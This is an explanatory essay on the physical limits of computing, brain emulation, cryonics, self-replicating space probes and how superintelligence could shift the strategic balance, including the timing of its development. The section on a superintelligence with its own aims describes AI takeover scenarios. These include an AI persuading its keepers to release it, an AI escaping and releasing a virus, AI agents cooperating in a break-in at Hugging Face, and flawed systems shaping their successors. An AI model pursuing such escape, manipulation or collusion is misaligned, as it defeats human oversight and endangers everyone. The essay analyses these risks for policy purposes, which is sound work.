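Ordinary chips can't close most of that gap. If an energy barrier of only kT ln 2 protected a bit, heat could flip it about half the time, so a reliable transistor needs 10 to 100 times that energy. Chips must also charge the wires between transistors, and engineers have barely reduced the energy per millimetre of wire in the last decade or two. Ho and his co-authors estimate the limit at about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, and aim only to be right within a factor of ten. By their estimate, that is about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. It is about 400 times better than the Blackwell Ultra, based on that chip's advertised speed. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that pace, engineers would reach the limit in 20 to 25 years.

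A computer must avoid erasing information to get below Landauer's limit. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) states that known physics sets no minimum energy for reversible computing if the circuits also change state gradually. But reversible programs need extra memory, and such circuits run slowly.

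The mechanical computer in Drexler's *Nanosystems* works mostly without erasing bits. It uses sliding rods about a nanometre wide instead of wires. A knob on one rod can block another rod that crosses it, so the first rod's position determines whether the second can move. Drexler calculated that a processor equivalent to a million transistors would fit in a cube 400 nanometres wide, carry out a billion instructions a second and use 60 nanowatts. If each of its million switches erased a bit at every step, the processor would produce about 50 times as much heat, so the design depends on rods that return to their starting positions without erasing anything.

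An efficient processor today carries out perhaps 10^10 or 10^11 instructions per joule, while Drexler's would carry out more than 10^16. Ordinary chips already run at a similar clock speed, so the advantage is in energy and size. Nobody has built one of Drexler's gates at the size he proposed, and making them would require accurate mechanosynthesis. Other reversible computers might not require it. In 2014 Naoki Takeuchi and his colleagues in Japan demonstrated a reversible gate made from superconductors, though it works only a few degrees above absolute zero and the refrigerator uses far more energy than the gate.

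Better computers would speed up AI research. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. With chips 400 times as efficient, the same electricity could run eight billion, and research would be about 90 times as fast, according to the idea production function with λ at 0.75. Some of those researchers could design even better chips. However, an AI company can copy new software in minutes, while a finished chip design takes months to pass through a factory, which may first need new machines. Hardware would therefore improve more slowly than software, at least until somebody had a nanofactory.

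### Scanning a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) divides uploading into three steps: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to produce a model, and running the model on a computer.

A brain emulation must reproduce the processes inside the brain that cause behaviour, as well as the behaviour itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

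To scan a brain, researchers preserve it after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped so far |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | All |
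| Fruit fly | More than 166,000, with the nerve cord | All |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked |

The mouse sample is about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain, and the human sample is about 0.00007 per cent of a human brain. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the fly map, which shows the wiring of a male's brain and nerve cord, in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

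Mapping brains is quickly getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. But Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the same authors, argues that researchers could now map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected this to take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion. The new estimate relies on a gel that swells brain tissue to 20 times its size, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and AI that corrects errors in the tracing.

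At the same price per cubic millimetre, mapping a human brain would cost nearly $300 billion. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, so this estimate could be far too low. Thousands of microscopes can scan different slices at once, and AI can do the checking, so abundant robots and AI would speed up the work enormously.

### From a wiring diagram to a working model

A wiring map, or connectome, isn't enough to emulate a brain. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm C. elegans in 1986, but 40 years later models of its 302 neurons still reproduce only particular behaviours. A connectome records how many connections two neurons share but not how strong they are, how long signals take, or how each neuron responds to them. It also leaves out most effects of hormones and other chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

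Philip Shiu and his colleagues tested how far the wiring alone could go in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, published in 2024. Each of their model neurons follows a simple rule:

τ × dV/dt = V₀ − V + I

V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting value, I the input from other neurons and τ the time over which the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. All the neurons have the same threshold and τ. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses, or contact points, multiplied by one constant for the whole brain. It is positive if the first neuron excites the second and negative if it inhibits it.

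When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the network to a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. The model also predicted which neurons in between would matter, and the team tested these predictions by activating those neurons with light in living flies. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that some of the predictions were right and others wrong. That is impressive for a model with so few adjustable numbers, but feeding and grooming are largely inborn. A person's memories depend on how experience has strengthened or weakened connections, and this model estimates the strength of connections only crudely.

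Some recent claims go much further than the science. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems said it had uploaded a fruit fly and showed a virtual insect that walked, groomed itself and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the brain model came from Shiu's paper and that Eon had not released the new part, which connects the brain to the body. The company plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

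After the male fly's connectome appeared, hobbyists made it play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The simulated fly in one game had learned a single song and barely used its vision. In some projects, a flexible learning program attached to the connectome produced most of the performance.

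Computers are a smaller obstacle than the missing measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, a human brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, the combined memory of 4,500 to 9,000 Blackwell Ultra chips. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, taking about ten hours to cover five minutes of brain activity. It showed that computers can simulate that many neurons, but it did not emulate any particular person's brain. Asimov Press explains that the team guessed most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real connections.

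To fill in the missing values, researchers need to record a living brain and then map the same brain, but they have almost no such pairs of data. No method has yet captured single spikes from over 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that this will be done for a whole mammal in the foreseeable future. They suggest learning how structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, and using that relationship to interpret maps of larger brains. AlphaFold is an encouraging precedent, but it learned from a large collection of measured proteins.

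A superintelligence could collect the equivalent data fairly fast, since small animals grow in days and robots could study thousands at once. But nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation would need. If memories depend on the states of individual molecules as well as on connections, both the scan and the computer would have to be far larger.

None of this requires molecular manufacturing. Molecular machines might help by recording living brains from the inside, but the scan needs only better versions of existing microscopes. The essay for Asimov Press predicts a human brain emulation within decades, without assuming a superintelligence. Because the scan destroys the brain, people would still disagree about whether the person had survived or only been copied.

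### What cryonics preserves

According to *A history of transhumanist thought*, Benjamin Franklin wished for a way to preserve drowned people and revive them centuries later. Cryonics companies now store a few hundred people in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. Chemical reactions practically stop at that temperature, so a patient hardly changes in a century. Most of the damage happens earlier, between the time the heart stops and the end of cooling.

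The best-known danger in cryonics is ice, whose crystals tear cells apart. Since the early 2000s, companies have tried to replace much of the body's water with antifreeze chemicals so that the tissue hardens like glass. Doctors may eventually be able to reverse this process in small organs. In 2023, researchers at the University of Minnesota stored rat kidneys this way for up to 100 days, warmed them evenly with magnetic particles and transplanted them into rats, and the kidneys kept the rats alive. In 2025, a German team reported that slices of mouse brain regained electrical activity after similar treatment.

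A human brain is much larger, and a cryonics patient has usually been old, ill and without blood flow for some time. To revive one, doctors would have to:

- warm the whole brain quickly and evenly enough to prevent ice
- remove the antifreeze, which is toxic
- mend the cracks that form when a large glassy object cools
- repair the harm caused by lack of oxygen
- cure whatever killed the patient, including old age
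- supply a new body, if the company kept only the head

No ordinary drug or surgical tool could do all this. Repairing billions of damaged cells in place would need something like Freitas's medical machines, and some would have to work before the tissue thawed. Revival in the original body therefore depends on molecular manufacturing more than anything else on Bostrom's list does, except perhaps Drexler's computer. It also depends on a treatment for ageing.

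The alternative is to scan the preserved brain and run it as an emulation, which would require no living tissue. A better preservation method already exists for this purpose. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation gave its prize for large mammals to a team that had preserved a pig's brain with glutaraldehyde, a chemical fixative, before cooling it. The brain's connections looked intact under an electron microscope. But the fixative permanently locks proteins together, so nobody expects such a brain to work again.

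Either approach works only if the information survives. A damaged memory might be reconstructed from what remains, but if two different memories would have left exactly the same remains, no intelligence could work out which one the patient had. Researchers don't know how much memory survives typical cryonic preservation, and a superintelligence couldn't improve the preservation of people who are already frozen. Those patients can wait, though, so it hardly matters to them whether the technology takes ten years or 200.

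### Mood control and virtual reality

People already change their moods with drugs, but with little precision. In trials, about half of depressed patients respond to an antidepressant, compared with more than a third who respond to a placebo. Implants can be more precise. In 2021 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco described a woman with severe depression whose implant detects a pattern of brain activity linked to her symptoms and responds with a small electric pulse. She improved quickly, but her doctors had to spend days finding the right places in her brain. Gene therapy can make longer-lasting changes, and European regulators approved one in 2022 that helps children who can't make enough dopamine. Molecular manufacturing might provide smaller implants, but fine control would mainly require knowing which circuits produce which feelings. Doctors would learn much of that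 from slow trials in people, which a good brain emulation could shorten.

Fully realistic virtual reality is much easier to achieve for some senses than for others. Sharp human vision distinguishes about 60 points per degree, so filling the whole field of view at that sharpness would take about 100 million pixels, a few times more than the best headsets have. Better chips and screens should be enough. No headset can make someone feel a hug, the weight of a suitcase or a long fall. A machine could send those sensations directly to the nerves, but present brain implants have about a thousand electrodes, while each optic nerve has about a million fibres. Connecting that many fibres safely might need molecular machines. An uploaded person would not need this connection, because a program could supply all of the emulation's sensory signals.

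### Colonising the universe with six hours of sunlight

The most detailed study of Bostrom's self-reproducing probes is Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They argue that humanity could send probes to every reachable galaxy using about six hours of the Sun's energy output. Epoch AI considers this a striking example of exploratory engineering.

Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds whatever is needed next, including more probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume it weighs 30 grams. An acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak that makes more acorns, so they consider 30 grams reasonable for a machine with arms and an AI. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a cautious design that Freitas published in 1980.

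A fixed launcher, such as a very long electromagnetic gun, would accelerate the probes, so they would need fuel only to slow down. The fuel they need follows from the relativistic rocket equation:

v = c × tanh((u / c) × ln(m₀ / m₁))

Here v is the speed the probe must lose, c the speed of light, u the effective speed of the exhaust, m₀ the launch mass and m₁ the mass of the replicator. For a nuclear fission rocket, they take u to be about 4 per cent of the speed of light. To stop from half the speed of light, the probe must then be about a million times as heavy at launch as the replicator.

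| Rocket | Launch mass | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the title refer only to the time needed to power the launches. The journeys could take billions of years, and the launches would use all the power from collectors surrounding the Sun, which would have to be built first. A single fusion probe needs about 1.8 × 10^21 joules, which is more than three years of the world's present energy use.

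Armstrong and Sandberg propose to build the collectors from Mercury. Machines powered at first by one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface would mine the rock and fire it into space. Other machines there would turn half of it into thin mirrors and send the power these collect back to Mercury, which would allow faster mining. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to process each batch of rock and put the collectors into orbit, and calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

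That five-year delay largely determines how fast the project goes. By the paper's figures, a collector takes about three days to gather enough energy to lift the material for another, so without the delay the number of collectors could double about every two days. With the delay, the number doubles about every eight or nine months. If robots could do the work in six months instead of five years, the whole project would take roughly five years.

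Small changes in rocket efficiency also have large effects. The fission design uses 90 per cent of the theoretical energy of its uranium. At 50 per cent, the probe would weigh about 3,400 tonnes instead of 35, and the launches would take two days instead of half an hour. For the antimatter rocket, the study counts only the energy stored in the antimatter, while today's accelerators use roughly a billion times more energy to produce it.

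Dust is a greater danger. At 99 per cent of light speed, hitting a speck of a few billionths of a gram would be like a grenade blast. Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 probes to each galaxy so that one survives. But the number needed rises exponentially with the density of dust. With ten times as much dust, reaching each of the farthest galaxies would take about 700 trillion probes. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design.

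The largest assumption is that "any task that can be performed, can be automated". The mines and factories on Mercury depend on it because they must run, repair themselves and multiply without people. The replicator depends on it too, and must also work after lying dormant for millions or billions of years. NASA designed a self-copying lunar factory in 1980, but nobody has built one, and no existing factory makes all its own parts. Armstrong and Sandberg expect people to have such machines within "the next few millennia", but don't estimate how much sooner a superintelligence could build them.

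The probes don't strictly need molecular manufacturing, since the 500-tonne replicator uses larger machinery. With that payload, powering all the fission launches would take 938 years instead of half an hour, which is still very short on a cosmic timescale.

A single probe to a nearby star would need no collectors around the Sun. At a tenth of the speed of light, the rocket equation requires a launch mass only about 12 times that of the replicator. Even if the engine brought the launch mass to 50 kilograms, a large power station could supply the launch energy in about 17 months, and the probe would reach the nearest star about 42 years later. The replicator is a much bigger obstacle than energy, because nobody has built a machine of any size that can land on an asteroid and copy itself.

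## How these technologies would change the strategic position of states and of humanity

A country that starts an industrial explosion one year before its rival will have twice the rival's industry if industry doubles every year, and about 4,000 times as much if it doubles every month. What counts is how many doublings fit into the head start:

leader's industry / rival's industry = 2^(head start / doubling time)

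| Head start | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

The formula assumes that both countries start with equal industries and grow equally fast. A country with a tenth of its rival's industry would need more than three doublings to match it. If the leader runs short of materials or sunlight, the rival starts to catch up.

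### When a lead becomes decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for one actor to achieve complete world domination. He looked at how far ahead the winners of past technology races had been. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union. If similar gaps separate AI projects, whether one project gains such a lead depends on how long the step to superintelligence takes. The first project will probably finish before the second one starts if the step takes days or weeks, but several projects will advance together if it takes decades.

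Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, made a similar point about companies in an interview with Wiblin (2026). According to the summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a laboratory that is one year behind stays one year behind while progress is steady. If progress suddenly accelerates, the same laboratory could end up many years behind, measured at the old pace of progress.

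The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not achieve world domination. By the middle of 1948 it had only about 50, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union. A superintelligence that designed a better weapon would also need time to produce it, so a lead in design would be decisive only if production were fast.

Theft can shorten a lead too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the American bomb. Stealing an AI model could be even more useful, because the model is a file that runs as well for the thief as for the owner. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. The thief would still need chips to run the model. A thief with a tenth of the owner's chips could run a tenth as many AI researchers, and its research would be five to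 six times slower under the idea production function (with λ at 0.75).

Even without theft, knowledge spreads as researchers change jobs and companies sell access to their models. Chan and colleagues think this could help preserve the balance of power, but they also warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. If a state's strength doubled every month, knowledge that took a year to spread would do little to help its rivals.

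A rival with nuclear weapons can threaten the leader as long as deterrence holds. If the rival expects to lose this protection, it might attack while it still can. In the early 1960s, the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China produced a bomb.

### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Other states would want to stop a superintelligence project whether or not the state running it could keep control, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would let that state impose its will on everyone else. If every government knew this, none would make an open bid for domination.

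The attacks could become more severe in steps:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training of the AI model.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre or its power station.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors consider these attacks hard to prevent. No present defence can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, to build them far from cities, and to let inspectors check what the centres are for. They expect the stand-off to postpone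 superintelligence while states work out how to verify one another's promises, but don't want the stand-off to last for decades.

Critics, including the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubt that governments could tell when to attack. The training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Suppose a rival has 20 large data centres, one of which is dangerous, and spies judge each of them correctly 95 per cent of the time. On average they will raise about one false alarm among the 19 harmless centres and about one true alarm at the dangerous one, so roughly half of their alarms will be false.

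Sabotage may also do too little damage to deter anyone. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether the threat of sabotage is similar enough to nuclear deterrence to work. A company that keeps copies of its model elsewhere might lose only a few months if someone destroyed a data centre, while a nuclear attack could destroy the whole country. A government might therefore risk losing a data centre even if it would never risk a nuclear attack.

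Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer secret attacks because these are less likely to start a war. But training runs sometimes fail by themselves, so the victim might not realise that anyone had interfered, and then it wouldn't take the attack as a warning to stop. The proposal therefore also requires each side to know that the other is ready to attack, and this knowledge would help it to prepare a defence.

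The technologies on Bostrom's list could remove the conditions for this kind of deterrence. Today's largest AI projects are easy to see by satellite because they need huge buildings and hundreds of megawatts of power. If chips became 400 times as efficient, which is about the limit for conventional chips, a data centre that now needs one gigawatt would need only 2.5 megawatts. It could fit inside an ordinary warehouse, where spies would have much more trouble finding it.

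The argument is persuasive as a description of what frightened governments might do, but much less convincing as a way to keep them at peace. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count missiles, so each side could believe it would win a war.

### A superintelligence with its own aims

An AI system that wanted power for itself would face some of the same obstacles as a state. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the first superintelligence might kill all other agents, change their minds or block their attempts to interfere. Even one that could communicate only by text might persuade its keepers to release it. But it would still depend on people for electricity, spare parts and new chips, so if it killed everyone in its first week, its computers would soon stop working.

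A takeover therefore requires both overcoming people and managing without them. Hacking, persuasion or a virus might be enough to overcome people. Molecular manufacturing would help mainly with managing without them, by replacing human suppliers.

Bostrom's 2014 book includes a scenario in which hidden nanofactories release nerve gas or mosquito-like robots all over the world at once. He adds that an AI might instead manipulate politics and financial markets or take over existing weapons. Similarly, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky called his scenario of molecular machines, which starts with proteins made to order, a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

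Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), relies on molecular machines even less. In its main story, an AI called Sable escapes, earns money, recruits people and releases a virus that causes cancer. The survivors give it more computers and robots because they need its help to find treatments. Advanced molecular technology comes later, after people have lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible route. They argue that we can predict a superintelligence would win without predicting how, just as we can predict that the best chess program will beat a human without predicting its moves.

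The chess analogy leaves out the starting position. In chess, both players begin with the same pieces, but a grandmaster with only a king and a pawn would lose to a decent amateur with a full set. A new superintelligence would have no factories, mines or army. How much that matters depends on how quickly it could get them, and molecular manufacturing could shorten that time.

Suppose an AI controls 100,000 robots and needs 100 million to run the industries that keep it running. That is about ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year and ten months at one a month. People would have time to notice, although they might not object if the robots were making them rich. If nanofactories doubled in number every day, people would have about ten days. Molecular manufacturing, or something equally fast, is necessary for the argument that an AI could take over almost without warning,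 but not for the argument that it could take over at all.

Two critics object instead to the assumption that one AI would be far ahead of all the others. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that before any system could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems would either have killed people in more boring ways or have greatly advanced human research. In her review of the 2025 book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier wrote that the book's proposals depend on the danger coming from a single superintelligence that no other system could monitor or counter.

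Having many AI systems makes a takeover harder only if people can trust at least some of them. The systems might instead cooperate with one another, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did. Chan and colleagues also worry that badly behaved systems could secretly shape the next generation during its development.

### Whether superintelligence should come before nanotechnology

If superintelligence and molecular manufacturing are both dangerous, it may be safer to develop one before the other. Bostrom argued in 2003 that superintelligence should come first, because a friendly superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safe. He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

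Let s be the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, and n the chance that nanotechnology does so if people have to manage it alone. The total risk is then

superintelligence first: s

nanotechnology first: n + s − ns

The last term avoids counting the same catastrophe twice. If s is 30 per cent and n is 10 per cent, the total risk is 30 per cent when superintelligence comes first and 37 per cent when nanotechnology does, so Bostrom's order is safer.

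This changes if people use the extra time to make superintelligence safer. If waiting lowers s to 20 per cent, the total for nanotechnology first falls to 28 per cent. The two orders are equally dangerous when the later value of s is

(s − n) / (1 − n)

which is about 22 per cent here. Safety research would have to remove roughly a quarter of the original risk. But if n is larger than s, even perfect safety research can't make up for facing nanotechnology alone.

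The calculation also assumes that a friendly superintelligence would remove all the danger from nanotechnology. If half of it remained, Bostrom's order would carry a total risk of 33.5 per cent, and developing nanotechnology first would be worthwhile if the delay lowered s to about 26 per cent. On the other hand, molecular manufacturing would make very powerful computers, which could make it easier to build superintelligence in a hurry. If this raised s to 40 per cent, the total risk of developing nanotechnology first would be 46 per cent.

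Bostrom's conclusion is therefore sound only if waiting wouldn't help much. The choice he described may also never arise, because AI is much further along than molecular manufacturing. People who now want to delay superintelligence mostly hope for better safety research, and few expect nanofactories to arrive in the meantime.

### Weighing the risk against deaths from ageing

Delay would also postpone any life extension that superintelligence might bring, and about 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these deaths against the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, considering only the interests of people alive now. He compares the choice to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition, who may reasonably accept a dangerous operation.

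In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

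That doesn't mean people should build it today at a risk of 97 per cent, because they could wait for it to become safer. Bostrom's model of waiting implies that they should go ahead once the risk has fallen to

s* = (m₀ − m₁) / (g + m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death now (1/40), m₁ is the yearly risk afterwards (1/1,400) and g is the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. If the danger falls by 10 per cent a year, g is about 0.105 and s* is 19 per cent. A risk that starts at 50 per cent takes 9.4 years to fall to that level, as in the table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

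The result depends heavily on who is choosing. An 80-year-old with about eight years left would go ahead at a risk of 54 per cent, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left would wait until the risk fell to 13 per cent. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from speed, and he thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date.

It also depends on how much superintelligence could do about ageing. If it added only 20 years to the average life, s* would be about 6 per cent, and the wait starting from a 50 per cent risk would roughly double, to between 19 and 20 years. Slow clinical trials would matter less. If the treatments came 20 years after superintelligence but still gave people 1,400 years on average, s* would fall only from 19 to 18 per cent. Expecting a cure for ageing to take a few decades is therefore not a good reason to reject the model's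 short waits, though doubting that ageing can be cured is.

Ageing treatments that arrive without superintelligence would also justify waiting longer for it. Bostrom imagines a 90 per cent fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years. People would then face no more risk of death in waiting 50 years than they do now in waiting less than ten.

He leaves out people not yet born, which greatly changes the result. If the only loss that counts is the end of humanity, m₀ becomes the yearly chance that something else destroys it, and m₁ becomes zero if superintelligence would remove that danger. With other dangers at 0.5 per cent a year, it is best by the same formula to wait until the risk is about 4.5 per cent, which takes 23 years instead of nine. Binder used a model of this kind in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per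 cent could be worth taking.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that people do care about future generations, so a calculation that ignores them doesn't reflect the values of even the people it covers. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 per cent chance of everyone's death in exchange for a thousand-year life. His main complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk.

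Readers of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar objections, including that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble humanity's future on a small chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this way of judging as the whole of ethics, but thinks it could be part of a more complicated view. One reader defended him by arguing that people spend far more on living relatives than on distant descendants. They do, but most parents would not accept a large risk to their children in order to live for centuries themselves.

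Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, but he sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that developers should reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, because researchers learn most about safety when they can study the actual system. This advice assumes a company could keep such a system for a year without using it, losing control of it or having it stolen.

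### Fast technology and slow institutions

A pause would also give governments time to think. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would begin three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

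AI advisers could help leaders understand their choices, but people would still have to read, argue and vote. Some problems would also arise before there was a superintelligence people could trust to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to prepare agreements in advance, especially agreements to share power, since a state that already dominates the world has little reason to sign one.

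A state that reached Mercury or the asteroids first could keep growing after rivals limited to Earth had to stop. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so an industry that already used all the sunlight here could still double another 31 times. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space but leaves unclear who owns what a company mines there. A 2015 US law lets American citizens keep such materials. These rules are probably easiest to improve now, while nobody can mine an asteroid and the rules matter little.

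### Abundance as a reason for peace

Drexler is more hopeful. He argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) that great abundance would make it foolish to fight over shares, because everyone could gain so much by cooperating.

Suppose two states each own half of the world's resources, which are about to grow a thousandfold, and each values every doubling of its wealth equally. If they share the growth, each gets 10 doublings. If they fight, the winner takes everything and gets 11, while the loser gets none. A war would be worthwhile only for a state with more than a 91 per cent chance of winning, even if the war destroyed nothing.

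Drexler's argument is a good one against fighting for wealth, but it is weaker against fighting out of fear. A state may attack to avoid being at another's mercy, and no amount of wealth removes that fear if its rival is growing faster. Rendall and colleagues accept that scarcity might largely disappear as a cause of conflict, but they expect rapid shifts in power to make war more likely. Drexler's argument would be strongest if states could verify that nobody was using the new abundance to prepare an attack.

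### The danger from a few individuals

Peace between states would not keep cities safe if small groups could also destroy them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). He suggests that the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make with simple materials.

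If a million people could use such a weapon, and each had a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them would use it that year. Deterrence and good government can reduce the number of people who want to cause destruction, but not to zero. Bostrom concludes that civilisation would need far more effective policing and stronger global government to survive. He describes an extreme version, in which everyone wears a device that constantly monitors them, and admits that it could go badly wrong.

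The remedy, worldwide surveillance, could itself create a decisive strategic advantage, because whoever controlled it could use it to stay in power forever. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. It would be better to control the dangerous machines, for instance with the limits on nanofactories that Drexler suggested, than to watch everyone. A technology explosion would make the problem more urgent, because people would produce a century's worth of inventions in a decade.

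### Whether to slow AI development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. For Amodei this was a considerable change of emphasis, since Häggström had accused him earlier in the year of pressing full speed ahead. The American government has been less receptive. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence.

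Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary pause in AI development would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and no country could check that the others had stopped. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. It might come too early, drive the work into secret military projects or become permanent. Better chips could also accumulate during the pause, so AI would advance dangerously fast once the pause ended.

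Ord is more optimistic about an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence. He argues that today's sceptics assume the danger will always seem as abstract as it does now, but that governments may soon be able to see it in systems that already exist. He also recalls that negotiators in an earlier arms race solved the problem of trust by having weapons sawn in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Nobody has an equally convincing way to show that a computer program no longer exists, so an agreement would probably have to cover chips and data centres.

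A company that is ahead can already slow down a little without a treaty. In the scenarios that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses to study safety tests, danger falls by 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then by 25 per cent a year for one year, and often by 5 per cent a year for the next five. A company with a lead of 0.3 years could use all of it to cut a 20 per cent risk to 14 per cent. If its competitors agreed to wait another year, the risk would fall to about 10.5 per cent, and five more years would bring it to about 8 per cent. Bostrom chose these rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones.
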